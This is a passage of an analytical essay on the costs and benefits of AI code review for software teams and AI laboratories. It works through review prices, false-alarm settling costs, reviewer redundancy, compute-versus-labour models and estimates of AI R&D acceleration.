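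Simpler reviews cost much less. Kilo, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, measured an average of $1.04 for reviews with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.06 for reviews with Kimi K2.5, which found fewer issues. It then considered a team of ten developers who open 660 pull requests a month. At $20 each, reviewing them all would cost $13,200. If the team used Opus for the most important fifth and Kimi for the rest, it would pay about

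132 × $1.04 + 528 × $0.06 ≈ $169.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured what a laboratory gets for a few more cents. Three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 were:

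| Effort | Price per review | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.04 | 37 | 2 |
| Medium | $0.09 | 26 | 2 |
| High | $0.12 | 25 | 2 |

Raising effort from low to medium cost $0.41 for each extra wrong patch caught, while raising it from medium to high caught only one more, at a cost of $2.30. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, cost less than a cent per review at high effort. It accepted 28 wrong patches and rejected four correct ones. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests may require something that wasn't in the original bug report.

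Messy code makes reviews more expensive. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had the same AI agents review 465 pull requests and fix the problems they found. They compared token use with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. A typical pull request in healthy code (9.7) would therefore take about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than one in unhealthy code (2.8). Most of the difference seems to come from the size of the files the agents had to read.

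### How many copies to buy

The rule also works for extra reviews if d is the share of bugs that the new review finds and the earlier ones missed. In the earlier example of blind spots, each copy has a 10% chance of missing each bug in one half of the set and a 90% chance of missing each bug in the other half. The table shows what each extra copy saves on average when one run in five has a serious bug.

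| Copy | Extra bugs found | Saving on a $2,000 run | Saving on a $2 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | $200 | $200,000 |
| 2nd | 9% | $36 | $36,000 |
| 3rd | 4.5% | $18 | $18,000 |
| 10th | 1.9% | $8 | $7,700 |
| 66th | 0.005% | $0.02 | $21 |
| 67th | 0.005% | $0.02 | $19 |

At $20 a review, the laboratory should buy two copies for the $2,000 run and 66 for the $2 million run. The 66 copies cost $1,320 and together miss about 0.05% of the bugs. But if the laboratory has a second type of reviewer with the opposite blind spots, four reviews of each type cost $160 and miss only

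0.09⁴ ≈ 0.007%.

A ninth review would save about $13, so the laboratory should stop at eight.

Even for a run worth $1 billion, only 125 identical copies would be worth buying. Most of Aschenbrenner's thousand copies would be worth their compute only if they did different jobs, such as reading different files or testing different choices.

The number of reviews worth buying for an expensive run depends heavily on the hardest bugs. In the other case from the section on blind spots, copies always miss 32% of the bugs, always find another 32% and have an even chance of finding each of the rest. The first two copies do exactly as well as before, but only 12 copies are worth buying for the $2 million run, and they still miss the hardest 32%. The expected loss from those bugs is 0.2 × 0.32 × $2 million = $128,000. The laboratory could afford several expert reviews or small reruns to look for them.

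A second copy may be worthless. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews at high effort, and it reached the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Repeated reviews did find new bugs in several of the experiments described earlier, but those reviewers listed every problem they saw, which leaves more room for variation than a single verdict does.

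### The cost of settling findings

The simple rule leaves out the work of dealing with what reviewers report. Suppose each review has a 5% false alarm rate. If the false alarms are independent, ten reviewers will flag

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

or 40% of the experiments that have no serious bug. Copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so ten copies would probably flag fewer.

Somebody has to settle each alarm by finding out whether the bug is real. If f is the false alarm rate and s is the cost of settling an alarm, a first review pays when

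p × d × L > c + s × [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the review raises an alarm, whether real or false. Say an expert needs half an hour to settle each alarm, which costs $500. The chance of an alarm is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, so settling alarms adds an average of $70 to the $20 review. The review now pays only on runs worth more than $900, up from $200.

False alarms matter most for cheap runs. On the $2,000 run, the second copy would cost $20 to run, plus $20 for false alarms and $9 to settle the additional real bugs it finds. This $49 total exceeds the $36 it would save, so the laboratory should buy only one copy. On the $2 million run, the number of copies worth buying falls only from 66 to 59.

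The imbalance is similar at real prices. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django patches that had passed the original tests was wrong. At that rate, Opus at high effort would reject about 14% of patches. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to settle each rejection, at an illustrative $100 an hour, the engineer's time costs about $3.50 for every patch reviewed, nearly 30 times the price of the review itself.

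A reviewer that is cheap to run can therefore be expensive once someone has to read its reports. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), another benchmark from Snyk, compared several AI tools that search for security flaws. The cheapest, Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $0.47 for each known flaw it found, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 cost $0.54. But the Codex Security setups reported about 5 to 8 problems for every known flaw, while the Claude Code setups reported 1.2 to 1.3. If reading each report costs $25, finding a known flaw would cost at least $120 with Codex Security and about $31 to $34 with Claude Code. Some of the extra reports may be real flaws that the benchmark didn't list, which would make Codex Security a better buy than these figures suggest.

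A reviewer that catches nearly every bug can still raise more false alarms than real ones if bugs are rare. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers that had to explain each bug and propose a fix caught over 99% of buggy programs but also rejected 16% of correct ones. If 10 programs in every 100 had bugs, these reviewers would reject about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones. Asking for the explanation and fix slightly increased false rejections, but it may still be worthwhile because a developer can check a specific diagnosis faster than a verdict alone.

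Another copy can do some of the settling. Suppose a confirming copy investigates each alarm for $20 and passes on 90% of the real ones and 25% of the false ones, as in the earlier example of verification. Ten independent reviewers would then send a person

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^10 ≈ 0.12,

or 12% of the clean experiments instead of 40%.

For a single review, the confirming step lowers the total cost from $90 to

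$20 + 0.14 × $20 + 0.10 × $500 ≈ $73.

Having a confirming copy discard doubtful reports also lowers the detection rate from 50% to 45%. On a $1,000 run, the laboratory saves $17 and loses $10 from the extra missed bugs, so the step is worthwhile. On a $2 million run, the saving is still $17, but the loss is $20,000. The copy should therefore discard doubtful reports only on runs worth less than about $1,700. On more expensive runs, it should list the most convincing reports first and leave the rest for someone to read.

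### Delay and compute

Anthropic's average review takes 20 minutes. Ten copies can work at the same time, so ten reviews need not take longer than one. But waiting for a person to decide whether an alarm is real could easily take a day, which would delay many experiments that had nothing wrong with them.

Waiting for a review costs the most when reserved processors sit idle. At Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of $1 per processor per hour, leaving 10,000 processors idle for 20 minutes costs about $3,300. The laboratory can avoid most of this cost by running something else first, or by starting the run immediately and stopping it if a copy finds a serious bug.

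Copies also use processors that could run experiments. When compute is scarce, the price of a review should reflect the value of the experiments it displaces, which may be higher than the market price. But if a bug mainly wastes processor time, scarcity raises L and c together and leaves the decision unchanged. With p × d = 0.1 and no settling costs, a review is worth buying if it uses less than a tenth of the processor time that the bug would waste, whatever an hour of that time is worth.

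### Where the shortage moves

As AI makes code easier to write, human review has become a bottleneck at many software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted coding agents at different times. Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 23% but did not significantly raise the number of completed tasks. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

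*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update of the study with data from 655 companies. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Companies accordingly put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. About 79% of the companies had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

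Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. The difference suggests that faster review would be very valuable, though it comes from a simulation. A company that sped up review by approving changes less carefully would get more code, but not the same gain in useful software.

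Buying AI reviews may not remove the bottleneck. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Most said AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded developers are more likely to turn to AI. Checking AI comments also takes time, and 89% of those asked how they responded to them said they had checked whether the comments were valid.

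*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should drop human review instead. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and the paper claims that the problems they catch and the agents miss no longer justify that time. Shen and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since even their most accurate setup accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Human reviewers might miss many of these too, but there were still many for them to find.

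One compromise is to use human reviewers only where the expected loss is high. At Meta, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled in a year, and the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. RADAR lets low-risk changes there skip human review. It also considers each automated tool's track record, which amounts to estimating p from experience. Adams and colleagues explain that a tool must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and that RADAR limits how many of its changes can go through in a day.

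Estimating L is more about deciding what is important. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a case where that judgement hardly matters. Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand. An agent left to run overnight found improvements he had missed. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where an objective measure exists, but found AI worse at anything "softer". An agent can use a measure of loss to check whether a setting works, but not to decide whether the company should care about the result.

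People may also have to decide which correct findings are worth acting on. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a trial at Ericsson in which developers judged 96% of an AI reviewer's 206 findings correct, but only 69% of those important enough to fix. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their own reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

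Someone also has to take responsibility for an AI review. One developer told Newman and colleagues that they avoided starting an AI review of a colleague's code because they would then be responsible for verifying everything it reported. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review their own code, but only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

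In Forethought's interviews about a company with 30 copies of each employee, one researcher feared that the copies would create work for each other, "all having to review each other's pull requests", until adding engineers slowed the company down. This need not happen if each change gets one review. Thirty copies that each write one pull request a day would need 30 reviews a day, or one per copy. But if every copy reviewed every other copy's changes, they would need 30 × 29 = 870 reviews a day. The fear is therefore most justified for work where changes affect each other, such as shared training code.

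People's workload would grow much faster if they had to settle the alarms. The copies in Forethought's scenario also think 30 times as fast, so they could produce up to 900 pull requests in the time an employee now takes to produce one. If reviewers raised alarms on 14% of them, as in the example above, each employee would have about 126 to settle. Copies would have to settle nearly all of these themselves, preferably by running the code, and leave people only the disputes they can't resolve by testing.

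## How much faster research would go with fewer bugs

If AI copies caught most of a lab's bugs, its research would speed up only in proportion to the time it now loses to them. AI companies don't publish that figure, so the most direct evidence is guesses by five researchers.

### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought held its interviews in March 2024, when AI tools mostly completed short pieces of code, and published them in March 2025. The researchers imagined the company described earlier, with 30 fast-thinking copies of each employee. The copies ran on separate processors, so they didn't reduce the compute available for experiments.

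Each researcher first recalled a project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would take in the imagined company. They then estimated how quickly AI as a whole would advance. Finally, the interviewers named possible savings one by one, such as "No experiments ever have bugs", and asked how large each would be.

The answers say how much sooner the experimental part of a project would finish. If experiments without bugs would take place s times as fast, bugs must now take up

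1 − 1/s

of the time. A 30% speed-up, for example, implies that bugs waste 1 − 1/1.3, or 23%.

| Researcher | Speed of experiments without bugs | Time that bugs now waste | Overall pace of AI progress with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 23% | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | 33% to 50% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 50% to 80% | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 50% to 80% | 2.5 to 10 times |
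| 5 | 1.05 times | 5% | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought sums up the last column as 2 to 20 times. The fifth researcher expected a large overall speed-up but almost nothing from removing bugs, so a high estimate for the first doesn't imply a high estimate for the second. Four of the five seem to have expected more from running experiments at smaller scales than from removing bugs. The exception was the first researcher, who expected only 5% from smaller scales.

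The highest figure, 80%, would mean that four of every five days of experiments are wasted. That is hard to believe for large runs, because laboratories usually try them at a small scale first. It is more plausible for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the effort and a researcher may spend days finding out why a result looks odd.

The two extremes can both be honest reports from the same laboratory. Suppose, as an illustration, that large runs use 80% of the experiment compute and lose 5% of it to bugs, while small experiments use 20% and lose half. The laboratory loses

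0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14,

or 14% of its compute. A researcher who runs only small experiments would say that removing bugs would double their speed. The whole laboratory would get only 1/0.86, or 1.16 times, as many valid runs.

The researchers may also have meant different things by "bugs". Some included misguided questions, and a person could easily spend half their time on experiments that turn out to address the wrong question. But a reviewer can prevent this only by knowing which questions are worth asking, so this part of the gain depends on research taste. For coding mistakes and faulty measurements alone, a loss of between 5% and a third seems more plausible than 80%. The error rates that reviewers have found in published papers can't narrow this range, because they measure mistakes in the text rather than wasted processor hours.

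Even these figures overstate what copies would achieve, since copies miss some bugs. If reviews prevented 60% of the time lost to bugs, the first researcher's 30% speedup would shrink to 16%, and a doubling of speed would shrink to 1.43 times the original speed. The gain for a whole project is smaller still, because experiments are only part of it. If experiments take up 50 days of a 100-day project, doubling their speed saves 25 days, making the project 1.33 times as fast.

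In another way, the figures understate the benefit. A silent bug that nobody finds doesn't slow the team down. Catching the leaked website would even delay the result, since the team would have to repeat the run. The benefit would come later, when the team avoided choosing its next ten filters based on a false measurement, and none of the five was asked about that.

Forethought found the five respondents through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. An average of so few answers would mean little, but the answers show that people who had done this work disagreed widely about how much experiment time is lost to bugs, with estimates ranging from 5% to 80%.

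### Preventing bugs as a source of compute

Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on the automated company. One said experiments were already waiting for processors, so extra labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

The formula that sceptics borrow from economics, known as CES, makes this objection precise. The pace of progress is

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

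where, as before, K is compute, L is labour and a lower ρ makes compute harder to replace. Forethought's company keeps K at 1 but raises L to 900. With a ρ of −0.4, 900^ρ is about 0.066, so the pace is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.066)^(−2.5) ≈ 4.8.

Preventing bugs acts like extra compute because the laboratory gets more valid runs from the same processors. If bugs waste 23% of processor time, removing them all is equivalent to raising K from 1 to 1.3. The last column of the table shows how much this adds to the pace of a company that already has 900 times the labour.

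| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour | Gain from 30% more valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 30 times | None | 14% |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times | 23% |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 5.7 times | 28% |

With today's labour, 30% more valid runs would raise the pace of research by about 14% at any of these values of ρ. If ρ is −0.4, automating the researchers would double the relative benefit of checking their experiments, because labour would be so plentiful that the pace would depend almost entirely on compute, and 30% more valid runs would bring nearly 30% more progress.

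Checking therefore brings the largest relative gain if sceptics are right about compute, but that gain is too small to support the more dramatic forecasts. At a ρ of −0.4, removing the bugs raises the pace from 4.8 to 6.2 times today's, still far below the 30 times that the copies would achieve without extra checking if ρ were close to 0.

### How scarce compute is

Nobody has a good direct estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI's argument for a low value, which Davidson quotes, starts from other industries, where labour and equipment usually complement each other. The ρ of −0.4 for American manufacturing comes from an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, since (0.7 − 1)/0.7 ≈ −0.4. With that elasticity, if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, companies use only about 7% more machines per worker. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according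 to Davidson.

Davidson objects that those estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a company with 900 times the labour. The estimates also tend to measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, and ρ appears to be closer to 0. A factory might need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could do it in days or weeks.

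Better algorithms may also let a laboratory run more experiments with the same compute. When an algorithm halves the processor time needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models. Davidson also finds the limits in the table implausibly low, given how many ways there are to use cheap labour, such as stopping failed experiments early. This reply is weaker because it assumes much of what the sceptic disputes, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the limit is low.

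Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and Davidson says the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with only 900 times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 30 if ρ is 0.

A comment on Davidson's essay argues from history against a low ρ, which would mean that compute and research labour are each nearly useless without more of the other. In the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model that set off the modern boom in neural networks, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If ρ were low, labour would have become a severe bottleneck and laboratories would have stopped gaining from more processors, but they kept buying them.

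But the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than compute in general. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as the largest run, the number a laboratory can afford is

E = 100 × C_total / C_frontier,

where C_total is all its compute and C_frontier is what the largest run uses. A laboratory with ten times the compute of its largest run can afford 1,000 such experiments. If it then buys ten times as many processors and makes its largest run ten times as big, it can still afford only 1,000. This input has therefore not grown by eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson accepts that the historical argument has less force against this version of the objection.

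Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments has probably fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than laboratories' total compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that laboratories can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but not that they could learn enough to progress 30 times as fast.

Epoch AI gave a newer reason for pessimism in 2026. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. For the same result, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in small runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. If much of the apparent improvement in software comes from larger runs, researchers with fixed compute will find progress harder than past trends suggest. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who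 helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

However, Epoch AI thinks that better training data accounts for much of the recent progress, and gains from data may depend less on scale. The Epoch AI author leans towards thinking bottlenecks are strong, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives roughly the same outcome a 10% to 40% chance, so their estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

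If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, the laboratory gains most from checks that protect them. Large runs already get more care than small ones, so fewer of their bugs remain to be found. But checking a small experiment, such as the $500 filter test in the earlier example, could also prevent a wasted large run by catching a false result before the laboratory scales it up.

### When one bug matters more than the average

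The study of Transformers and LSTMs also gives some evidence of how much a single error can hold back research. It estimates that most of the efficiency gained between LSTMs and modern Transformers came from adopting the Transformer and from replacing the 2020 scaling law with the Chinchilla law. The second change corrected a faulty set of experiments, and on this evidence that correction contributed more than many new inventions. The exact shares are doubtful, because the study extrapolated from runs up to about 100,000 times smaller than the ones it drew conclusions about.

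Epoch AI mentions that the researcher Parker Whitfill found another error in this literature, a bug in the code of a widely used 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress in language models. Fixing it barely changed the numbers.

An average over experiments hides the difference between many small bugs and one large one. Suppose 999 bugs each waste one day of a laboratory's computing, and one bug leads it to train the wrong size of model for two years, wasting half its compute. The small bugs waste 999 days in total, and the large one wastes 365. If asked how much faster experiments would finish without bugs, a researcher would think of the 999. Extra reading by copies would probably catch many of those, but the Chinchilla correction to model size took new training runs and a willingness to doubt a tidy graph.

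### A company with more thought per processor

The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses the question by comparing three imaginary companies, without choosing a value for ρ. The companies use the same total processor time, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia AI processor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
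| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's 100 best |
| Processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total processor-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. To them, a calendar year lasts 50 years and processors run 50 times slower. SlowCorp is the opposite, a company whose human researchers are fewer, slower and less able.

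Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to achieve what SlowCorp does in its week. It argues that if losing so much labour slows progress at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed progress up by at least about tenfold, unless today's companies happen to be at the exact point where more labour stops helping. Its best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

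The three companies differ in how much researcher time they have per processor-year. NormalCorp has 4,000 researcher-years for 10 million processor-years, so each researcher-year has to cover 2,500 processor-years. At SlowCorp, each one has to cover 625,000. AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years, or one for every processor-year. There, a run that used 1,000 processors for a day could get 1,000 days of expert thought, roughly the level of care Aschenbrenner describes.

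This picture assumes, as the essay acknowledges, that the AI researchers think differently enough from each other that a lack of variety makes little difference. Earlier evidence on shared blind spots makes this doubtful for checking. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that lost variety multiplies research speed by between 0.28 and 0.95, which would reduce the best guess of a 20-fold speedup to between 5.6-fold and 19-fold. One commenter worried that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one.

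Another commenter argued that AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain as much as SlowCorp would lose. SlowCorp would do badly partly because today's methods suit today's balance of people and processors. Its staff couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in a week, and they would have no established way to use 625,000 processors each. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have built better automatic tools and done much better. Part of SlowCorp's loss therefore comes from the disruption itself, so its failure exaggerates the value of labour.

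This is a strong objection to the number 10, because that number comes from an intuition about SlowCorp. It is a weaker objection to the general conclusion, because even a well-adapted SlowCorp would have to start most of its runs without anyone having thought about them.

### What has happened so far

AI already does a large share of the work at the companies that build it, so some acceleration should be visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look by outsiders so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data about models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

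METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

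Doubling the overall pace takes much more than double the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

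These observations can't settle the argument about ρ. With ten times the labour, the formula gives 3.2 times the pace when ρ is close to 0 and 2.4 times when it is −0.4. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish between these two results. The predictions differ clearly only at the much larger amounts of labour that the forecasts assume.

Some of the acceleration may also come from processors. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has every reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses the formula

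software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

and concludes that, after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The same formula shows how easily the effect of fewer bugs could escape notice. If Anthropic had got 30% more valid runs from its processors, progress would have risen by 1.3^0.45, or about 13%. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

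Counts of code are an even less direct measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, each researcher's output would be √8, or about 2.8, times what it was. This multiple stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, research as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast.

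Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and researchers now produce things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of every dependency in a project. If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. More bugs per line would lower it further, and fewer would raise it, but Kwa had no data on bugs. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", which suggests that copied judgement had contributed little by then.

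Neither the counts of code nor METR's assessment isolates the effect of fewer bugs. A laboratory could do so with an experiment of its own. It would send a random half of its planned runs to copies for review before launch, and later count how many runs in each half a bug had spoiled. Suppose bugs spoil 23% of 200 unreviewed runs and 9% of 200 reviewed ones. The standard error of the difference is

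√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

so a difference of 14 points would be almost four times as large as the error. The laboratory would have to audit both halves equally closely afterwards, because the silent bugs in the unreviewed runs would otherwise go uncounted.
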